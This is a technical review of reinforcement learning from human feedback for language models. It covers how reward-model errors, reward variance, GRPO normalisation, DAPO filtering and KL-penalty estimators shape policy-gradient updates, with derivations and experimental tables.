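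Beneficial errors are the surprising category, and they depend on how softmax policies learn. If the feature vectors are orthonormal, so that outputs do not share features, an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. For the same advantage, the logits of common outputs therefore change faster than those of rare ones. In one of Shang and colleagues' controlled experiments, the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad ones with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0. The mediocre output's logit then grows at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the best output's at $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, so the best output initially loses probability even though training uses the true reward. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the gradient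 shrinks towards zero and progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly rates the mediocre output at −1, that output's logit falls and the best output gains probability from the start.

The central theorem compares how long these two kinds of run take to bring the true reward close to its maximum. If the best output has initial probability $p$, the time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output the minimum rating. As $p$ goes to zero, the difference grows without limit. The guaranteed ratio of the two times grows much more slowly, as $p^{-1/13}$, so the best output must start out ten trillion times less likely for this ratio to increase tenfold.

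The theorem's assumptions are also narrow. All bad outputs must have the same true reward, which cannot be positive, and their total initial probability must lie in a small range that never exceeds 10%. The best output's initial probability must be below a threshold that depends on the rewards. Together, these conditions require the mediocre output to start with more than about 88% of the probability, whatever the rewards. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it must start with at least 92%, and the best output must start below roughly one in a million.

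In the controlled experiments, the best output started with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, far outside these limits. The policy still stalled, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from samples. Stalling therefore seems to happen under more conditions than the proof covers, although these experiments used policies with only five outputs.

Shared features can strengthen or remove the effect. If the best and the mediocre output have opposed feature vectors, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, and the policy may never reach the best output. If their vectors are similar, learning the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely. If they are extremely similar, a low rating for the mediocre output can prevent the policy from finding the best one. The same rating error can therefore help or hurt, depending on the policy's features.

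Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with verifiable rewards, not a learned reward model. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting or wording constraints at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy satisfying only that one. In such a setting, the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit keeps training from stalling on outputs that satisfy only one constraint, but training then depends on sampling a fully correct output often enough. With other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

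### Are errors on improbable outputs really benign?

The claim about improbable outputs rests on a bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a set of outputs $Z$, by at most $\Delta$, and no feature vector is longer than $B$. Train one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward from the same start. Up to time $T$, their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs, stays below $\epsilon$ if

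$$\pi_{\theta_0}(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for $T = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{-11}$ for $T = 2$. The three-output policy reached its highest true reward only at $T \approx 3.4$.

The bound is very pessimistic, as a policy with only A and C shows. The reward model again rates C at 2 and A at 1, although only A is good, and the probability $c$ of C now starts at 0.001. Each output has its own logit, so $c$ grows at a rate of $2c^2(1-c)^2$. For a small starting value $c_0$, C takes roughly $1/(2c_0)$ units of time to become as likely as A, or about 500 here. The bound guarantees that the two policies stay within 0.5 of each other only up to $T \approx 0.6$.

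However, C eventually dominates the policy's outputs. A long enough training run can exploit an error on an improbable output that would be harmless in a shorter run. Sampled gradients can delay this further, because the error has no direct effect until the policy happens to produce C.

The bound also applies to the total probability of all wrongly rated outputs. Nearly every long text is individually improbable under a language model, but errors linked to a shared feature affect many texts. If the reward model overrates every answer that contains a bulleted list, and a tenth of the policy's answers contain one, the relevant probability is 0.1, however rare each answer is.

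### Thirteen reward models and four language models

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred output gets the higher rating. This measure treats all wrong rankings alike. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough, because a reward model must also clearly separate the policy's likely outputs. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse output's rating is below the policy's average for that prompt. Another variant gives less weight to comparisons between improbable outputs.

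To test these measures, they trained four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 prompts, using each of 13 public reward models. They ran each combination of language model and reward model three times, with the leave-one-out baseline and a small KL penalty. Another reward model, ArmoRM, simulated the true reward. For each language model, they then computed the correlation between the reward models' ranking by accuracy and their ranking by the increase in simulated true reward.

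Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help. This result does not support the idea that errors on such outputs explain why accuracy predicts so poorly. However, the test is weak because the weights used each output's average probability per token, which greatly reduces the differences between outputs.

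For three of the 13 reward models, the table shows how much the increase in simulated true reward on training prompts depends on the policy. Each reward model's ranking accuracy is in brackets.

| Language model | OffsetBias-RM-8B (0.864) | internlm2-1.8b (0.828) | RM-Gemma-2B (0.778) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.278 | 0.220 | 0.329 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.376 | −1.945 | 0.403 |
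| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.236 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.187 | −0.969 | 2.011 |

OffsetBias-RM-8B was the most accurate of the 13 reward models and RM-Gemma-2B the least, yet RM-Gemma-2B gave the larger increase for three of the four language models. The internlm2 reward model was the best of all 13 for OLMo but badly damaged two of the other language models. With a GPT model as the judge, Llama-3.2-1B trained on internlm2 won only 0.9% of comparisons against its starting version, so the collapse was not specific to ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the collapse either. On that measure, internlm2 scored 0.850 for Llama-3.2-1B, higher than a reward model that produced an increase of 0.348.

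Ranking accuracy is measured on a fixed set of outputs, but the policy gradient depends on how the reward model's errors covary with the score function over the outputs the policy generates during training. Accuracy should therefore be less informative about the gradient the further the test data are from those outputs. In line with this, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark with different prompts, predicted the results of training much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did, and its correlations with those results were negative.

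### Collecting comparisons that correct the gradient

If only some errors affect the gradient, developers could choose which outputs annotators compare so that the labels correct those errors first. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, developed such a method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy itself as an implicit reward model:

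$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The aim is to maximise the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. This difference equals the average of $r^\star - r_\theta$ under the policy. By the expected-score identity, the derivative of $r_\theta$ inside this average averages to zero, so the gradient is $\operatorname{Cov}(r^\star - r_\theta,\, s_\theta)$. The ideal update therefore depends only on the part of the implicit reward's error that covaries with the score.

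Fitting the comparisons by maximum likelihood gives a different update direction. For a pair of outputs, let $d^\star$ be the difference in true reward and $d$ the difference in implicit reward. The pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\sigma(d^\star) - \sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at large differences, mistaking a difference of 6 for 5 counts less than 1/50 as much as mistaking a difference of 1 for 0, whereas the ideal gradient would count the two mistakes equally.

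Feng and colleagues compensate by making pairs with large differences more common. Part of the time, they draw both outputs from the policy. Otherwise, they draw one from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit reward, $\pi_\theta e^{r_\theta}$, and one from a version tilted the other way, $\pi_\theta e^{-r_\theta}$, each rescaled to sum to one. With suitable mixing probabilities and a weight for each prompt, a pair appears $1 + \cosh d$ times as often as it would under ordinary sampling, up to a constant. For small errors,

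$$\sigma(d^\star) - \sigma(d) \approx \sigma'(d)\,(d^\star - d), \qquad \sigma'(d) = \frac{1}{2(1 + \cosh d)},$$

so the extra frequency cancels the flattening exactly. The maximum-likelihood update then points along the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error. That error is small when the implicit reward is already nearly right, so the guarantee is weakest where the reward is most wrong. Feng and colleagues extend the result to PPO with a separate reward model, but only if training finds the exact best policy for each version of that model, which real runs do not do.

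The practical method, PILAF, simplifies the sampling. It draws half of the pairs from the policy. For the rest, it combines the policy's logits $h_\theta$ with the reference model's logits $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at every token, using $(1+\beta)h_\theta - \beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for one output and $(1-\beta)h_\theta + \beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the other. On average, a pair needs three model passes per token instead of two, and no extra labels.

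Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, simulated the annotators and also measured the final reward. In the iterative setting, the policy generated a large batch of outputs before each round of training, and Skywork-Reward-8B labelled the pairs. In the online setting, generation and labelling happened at every update. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

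| Setting | Sampling | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |
| Online, overfitted start | Ordinary | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| Online, overfitted start | PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

PILAF reached a better objective value than the two other sampling methods in the comparison, and in the iterative setting it matched the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training. In the ordinary online setting, it gained little reward, and most of the improvement came from staying closer to the reference model.

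These results support the gradient argument only indirectly, since they compare final policies and not update directions. The sampling also departed from the theory, because all the experiments used top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ and the iterative ones used a temperature of 0.7. More importantly, the simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model by design, and the experiments treated its reward as the true one. With human annotators, PILAF's better-chosen pairs would help a model learn more efficiently whatever the annotators prefer, including any consistent preference for confident but wrong answers.

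## How reward variance limits the size of the update

The covariance between reward and score determines which way a reward moves the policy and limits how far. If the reward hardly varies across the policy's outputs for a prompt, the expected gradient for that prompt is small, however high or low the reward is. This applies to a reward model's errors as much as to its correct judgements. Some widely used training algorithms remove this limit by rescaling the rewards.

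### A bound from the covariance form

Take a direction in parameter space, written as a vector $u$ of length 1. The rate at which the expected reward rises along $u$ is the covariance of the reward with the score's component in that direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations:

$$\big|u^\top \nabla_\theta J\big| = \big|\operatorname{Cov}(r,\, u^\top s_\theta)\big| \le \sigma_r \sqrt{u^\top F\, u}$$

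Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs to the prompt, and $u^\top F u$ is the Fisher information in the direction $u$, which is the variance of the score's component along $u$.

Under the three-output policy, the ratings 1, 0 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the score's variance for the logit of B is 0.21. The gradient for that logit therefore cannot exceed $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.275$ in size, and it is −0.24. If the reward model returned 5.01, 5.00 and 5.02 instead, the limit would be 0.00275 and the gradient would be −0.0024.

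Under this bound, a low-variance reward always gives a small gradient. A high-variance reward can also give a small or zero gradient if its variation has little or no correlation with the score.

### The earlier bound and its exponent

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma_r^{2/3}$$

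$L$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $\gamma$ is the largest first-order change in the logits at any position that a parameter change of length 1 can cause. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that token probabilities come from a softmax.

The exponent 2/3 comes from the method of proof, which splits the outputs into those whose reward lies within some distance $c$ of the mean and those further away. The near outputs contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far outputs have total probability at most $\sigma_r^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma_r^2/c^2$. Choosing $c = \sigma_r^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\sigma_r^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

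Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter limit from the same ingredients. Token scores at different positions are uncorrelated, and each position adds at most $\gamma^2/2$ to the variance of $u^\top s_\theta$. The Fisher information in any direction is therefore at most $L\gamma^2/2$, and

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le \gamma\, \sigma_r \sqrt{L/2}.$$

This bound scales linearly with the reward's standard deviation and with the square root of the output length, and it does not require rewards to lie in a fixed range. For outputs of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.01, it is about $0.07\gamma$, while the published bound is about $28\gamma$. Both bounds imply that the gradient goes to zero as the reward's standard deviation goes to zero.

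Both bounds hold for each prompt separately. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, which does not increase a low-variance prompt's small contribution relative to the other prompts.

### Early experiments on the GRUE benchmark

To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference answers. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models by the standards of 2024, on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. The rewards came from task-specific metrics or learned models, not from human preferences.

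Three of the seven datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering, so all its outputs received similarly low rewards. PPO changed the rewards of such prompts much less than those of other prompts. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO on NarrativeQA, and only 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On film reviews from IMDB, where most low-spread prompts already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

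These correlations could also arise because a policy cannot learn from good answers it never samples. The team therefore also trained classifiers on tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made hardly any progress in a reasonable time on the low-spread examples, while supervised training quickly learned them. In a simplified linear model, the time needed to classify such an example correctly grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma_r^2$ with reinforcement learning, but at most as fast as $\log(1/\sigma_r)$ with supervised training.

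Higher learning rates, different temperatures and a bonus for more random outputs did not help on the benchmark, but a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning did. On NarrativeQA, after supervised training on 1% of the prompts for 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to reward models trained on preferences. A reward model can rank every output correctly and still provide almost no gradient if its ratings are close together.

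Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time it takes for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount. The bound is proportional to $\bar v^{-1/3}$, where $\bar v$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own rating, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. Because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly during training, the proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small when the variance is low.

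Two further theorems concern policies in which every output has its own logit. One of them shows that for any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that ranks all outputs correctly but rates them so similarly that the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. The true reward can rise much faster under an almost completely inaccurate reward model that gives one good output the top rating and puts all the others far below it, in the wrong order. The time needed is then at most proportional to one over that output's initial probability.

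To test this on language models, the team split the UltraFeedback preference dataset, using 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train policies. They used ArmoRM to simulate the true reward and relabel the comparisons. They then trained five reward models that differed in how many of their comparisons came from the policy's own outputs, and built another by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their ranking. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

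| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% own outputs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% own outputs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% own outputs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% own outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
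| Simulated true reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B three times with each reward, for six epochs per run, using the leave-one-out baseline. The compressed reward, which ranked outputs perfectly, raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the simulated true reward. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

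After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise together, so comparing those five cannot separate their effects.

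The variance bound does not fully explain the results. In another experiment, with Pythia-1B, Razin and colleagues rescaled the reward models to have the same average initial variance, which makes the theorem's minimum time the same for all of them. Policies still tended to improve faster when trained with the reward models that had more variance before rescaling. In preliminary experiments, multiplying all rewards by a constant also left the trends unchanged. The researchers suggest that when the expected gradient is very small, sampling noise dominates its estimate, and scaling the rewards amplifies that noise too.

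### Why the result depends on the policy

The variance of the reward depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the reward model. Suppose a reward model rates one excellent output 1 and every other output −1. If the policy produces the excellent output with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 for a policy with $p = 0.5$ and 0.002 for one with $p = 10^{-6}$, so the same reward model can improve the first policy quickly and the second hardly at all. The remaining theorem in the 2025 paper builds on this dependence by constructing two reward models and two groups of policies with the same initial true reward, such that each reward model works quickly for one group and arbitrarily slowly for the other.

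Razin and colleagues found a similar dependence with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not increase as much. High variance speeds up training on whatever the reward model measures, and part of that variance can come from the reward error.

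### Errors that barely vary

The same inequality limits the push from a reward error $\delta$:

$$\big|u^\top \operatorname{Cov}(\delta, s_\theta)\big| \le \sigma_\delta \sqrt{u^\top F\, u}$$

The error's standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$ over the policy's samples, not its average size, limits how strongly it can push the policy. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by between 49.99 and 50.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, and the error pushes the policy less than many errors a thousandth of its size. Errors confined to rare outputs also have a small standard deviation. An error of 2 on outputs with a total probability of one in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as an error of 0.04 on half of all outputs.

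Small updates can still add up over a long run, and their effect also depends on what else makes the ratings vary. Once the policy answers a prompt well almost every time, the true reward varies little, and most of the remaining differences in rating may be errors. In that case the update for that prompt follows the errors, but it is small as long as the algorithm does not rescale the advantages.

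### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, does not leave it alone. It draws a group of $G$ outputs to the prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

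The squares of these advantages always average to 1. In a large group, the division turns the covariance into a correlation:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,\, u^\top s_\theta)}{\sigma_r} = \operatorname{Corr}(r,\, u^\top s_\theta)\,\sqrt{u^\top F\, u}$$

The reward's standard deviation has dropped out, so a reward that barely varies can produce as large an update as one that varies a lot.

Suppose a reward model rates four answers at 4.000, 4.001, 4.000 and 4.001. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.001 means that annotators would choose the higher-rated answer 50.025% of the time. Subtracting the mean of 4.0005 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0005 gives advantages of −1, 1, −1 and 1. Four answers rated 0, 6, 0 and 6 get the same advantages, although a difference of 6 means that annotators would choose the higher-rated answer 99.8% of the time. If rounding or some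 trivial feature of the wording caused the difference of 0.001, the update still pushes the policy towards the higher-rated answers as strongly as if the difference were 6.

Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the example shrink only to about ±0.83. The constant suppresses noise only where the spread is smaller than the constant.

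Without division by the standard deviation, the same group has advantages of ±0.0005, so the division multiplies its update by 2,000. Right-or-wrong rewards cannot produce such a large factor. In a group of eight answers, their smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, which occurs when exactly one answer differs from the rest, and the division then multiplies the update by 3. Evidence from verifiable rewards therefore covers only the mild effects of the division.

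### Arguments for and against the division

The division makes the update independent of the reward's units. Reward models differ in scale, and a single reward model can spread its ratings widely on some prompts and narrowly on others. Without the division, the prompts with the widest spread dominate a batch. The division also strengthens the signal from difficult problems with a verifiable reward. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. The spread is small in this case because correct answers are rare, and the difference between right and wrong is real.

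*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because this gives questions different weights depending on the spread of their rewards. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the mean reward but omits the division.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the new weights amount to a different objective. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and in large groups the divided gradient is

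$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

Training then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions instead of the average success rate. Raising $p$ from 98% to 100%, or from 0% to 2%, adds about seven times as much to this average as raising it from 49% to 51%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, likewise conclude that dividing by the standard deviation is not a harmless normalisation, because the standard deviation determines how strongly the policy learns from each question.

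In experiments with reasoning tasks, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the data. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, found that dropping the division made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, as on an easy dataset. When the standard deviation stayed fairly high throughout training, training worked about equally well with or without the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on the number puzzle Countdown.

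The evidence from learned reward models is less direct. Razin and colleagues repeated their comparison of public reward models using GRPO and state that the implications of their theory also apply to it. They varied the reward model and the policy but always divided by the group's standard deviation, so the experiment does not show whether that division helps. Their objection to scaling up rewards is still relevant, because the division scales rewards up most where the ratings differ least, and noise is likely to make up most of the difference there.

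Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch makes the update independent of the reward's overall scale but keeps the differences in reward spread between prompts. In a batch whose advantages have a standard deviation of 1, the group with ratings of 4.000 and 4.001 keeps its advantages of ±0.0005. Xu and Ding (2025) use this version in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, drawing one answer per prompt and taking the baseline from a running estimate of the policy's success rate on that prompt. With Qwen3-8B and verifiable rewards, their method beat GRPO by 3.4 percentage points on average over five mathematics benchmarks, measured by majority vote over 32 answers. The method also changes the baseline and the selection of prompts, so batch-wide division accounts for only part of the difference from GRPO. The batch-wide standard deviation can become very small if nearly all prompts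 in the batch are easy, and *Part I* reports unstable training in that case.

### Groups with identical rewards

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all $G$ answers in a group often receive the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the computation spent on the group. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$.

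DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all identical and continues sampling until it has enough groups whose rewards vary. If each replacement group comes from a newly drawn prompt and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, this filter increases the size of the expected update without changing its direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. If half of all groups have identical rewards, the expected update doubles.

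Filtering still requires generating the answers that it discards. Xu and Ding instead choose prompts before generating any answers. They sample each prompt with weight $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, where $\hat v$ is the policy's estimated success rate on that prompt. A prompt that the policy solves half the time gets about 3.7 times the weight of one it solves 99% of the time, and the added 0.05 ensures that every prompt can still be drawn.

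Learned reward models rarely give two different answers exactly the same reward, so a filter that discards groups with identical rewards removes almost nothing. When eight answers are equally correct, a verifier gives them all the same reward and the policy doesn't change, but a reward model gives them slightly different rewards. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these small differences into a full-sized update. Discarding such groups would require a minimum standard deviation set above the reward model's noise.

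## The KL penalty and the estimators whose gradient vanishes

The usual way to limit over-optimisation is a KL penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference model. Training systems have to estimate this penalty from sampled outputs, and one natural estimator has a gradient that averages to zero. With that estimator, the training logs show the correct divergence, but the penalty does not keep the policy close to the reference model.

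### The gradient of the divergence

For an output $y$, let $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which averages to the KL divergence over the policy's outputs. Changing the parameters changes both how often each output appears and the log-ratio of each output, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \ell\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}[\ell\, s_\theta] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_\theta]}_{0}$$

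The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $\ell$ is the score, whose average is zero. This leaves only $\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, s_\theta)$. The penalty therefore acts like a reward of $-\beta\ell$. It lowers the probability of outputs that the policy produces more often than the reference model does, and raises the probability of those it produces less often.

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, treats the sampled outputs as fixed. Differentiating a loss averaged over those outputs therefore misses how the parameters affect the probability of each output. If the loss is the log-ratio, the software computes only a term whose expected value is zero by the score-function identity.

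### Three estimators, differentiated

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed how to estimate the divergence accurately from samples. Three estimators from this work are in common use:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 + \ell$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. $k_2$ is slightly biased and varies less when the models are similar. $k_3$ adds a zero-mean term to $k_1$ that keeps the estimate unbiased and prevents it from being negative.

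A good estimate of the value need not have a good gradient. Differentiating each estimator on the policy's own samples gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_1] &= \mathbb{E}[s_\theta] = 0 \\
\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_2] &= \mathbb{E}[\ell\, s_\theta] = \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \\
\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k_3] &= -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s_\theta] = \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)
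\end{aligned}$$

The biased estimator $k_2$ has the intended gradient, but the gradient of $k_1$ doesn't contain the reference model. Adding $\beta k_1$ to the loss only subtracts the constant $\beta$ from the advantage $\hat A$ that weights each sampled score. Increasing $\beta$ therefore adds noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

The expected gradient of $k_3$ is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the resulting restraint on the policy incidental. Multiplying the added term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$ by any number $\lambda$ leaves the estimator unbiased but changes its expected gradient to $\lambda\, \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$.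 With $\lambda = -1$, the loss would still measure the original divergence correctly on average while pushing the policy away from the reference model. Liu (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, also argues for choosing the penalty by its gradient.

The alternative is to subtract $\beta k_1$ from the reward and treat it as a plain number that the software does not differentiate. The expected update is then

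$$\operatorname{Cov}(r - \beta\ell,\; s_\theta) = \nabla_\theta J - \beta\, \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is exactly the gradient of the penalised objective. Early RLHF systems based on PPO used this method.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the expected gradient of each version of the penalty with respect to each logit. A positive entry means the penalty lowers that logit.

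| Estimator | Differentiated as a loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.268, −0.145, 0.413) |
| $k_2$ | (−0.268, −0.145, 0.413) | (−0.218, 0.015, 0.203) |
| $k_3$ | (−0.100, −0.200, 0.300) | (−0.168, 0.055, 0.113) |

The intended gradient is (−0.268, −0.145, 0.413). When placed inside the reward, $k_2$ and $k_3$ lower the probability of B, even though the policy already produces B only a third as often as the reference model does. $k_2$ does this because squaring the log-ratio removes its sign. For $k_3$, the expected gradient inside the reward is $\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, and the subtracted term pushes the policy away from outputs that the reference model produces.

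### Outputs with many tokens

Training code usually computes the penalty token by token. The log-ratio of an output is the sum of its token log-ratios $\ell_t$, and with $s_t$ for the score of token $t$, the gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t \sum_{j \ge t} \ell_j\Big].$$

Log-ratios from before token $t$ contribute nothing in expectation to that token's gradient term, because the expected-score identity holds after every prefix. Those from later tokens remain, because the choice of token $t$ affects the text that follows. A loss that sums separate per-token estimates misses this effect. Suppose a first token is equally likely under both models but leads to a passage of 100 tokens whose log-ratios average 0.1. The full gradient attributes a total log-ratio of 10 to the first token, while a token-by-token loss attributes none to it.

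This also limits the result for $k_2$. This estimator gives the intended gradient if the code squares the whole output's log-ratio, but only part of it if the code squares each token's log-ratio separately. All of these results require fresh samples from the policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version needs to recover the exact gradient when the samples come from another distribution.

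### Experiments with the different versions

Tang and Munos first compared the estimators on a policy with 100 possible outputs. Minimising the $k_1$ loss made the divergence grow, probably because noise in its gradient moved the parameters at random. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the known answer. The $k_1$ loss again failed to restrain the policy, which drifted furthest from the reference model for a given reward. The $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient performed about equally well. The policy stayed close to the reference model in these runs, and there the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal.

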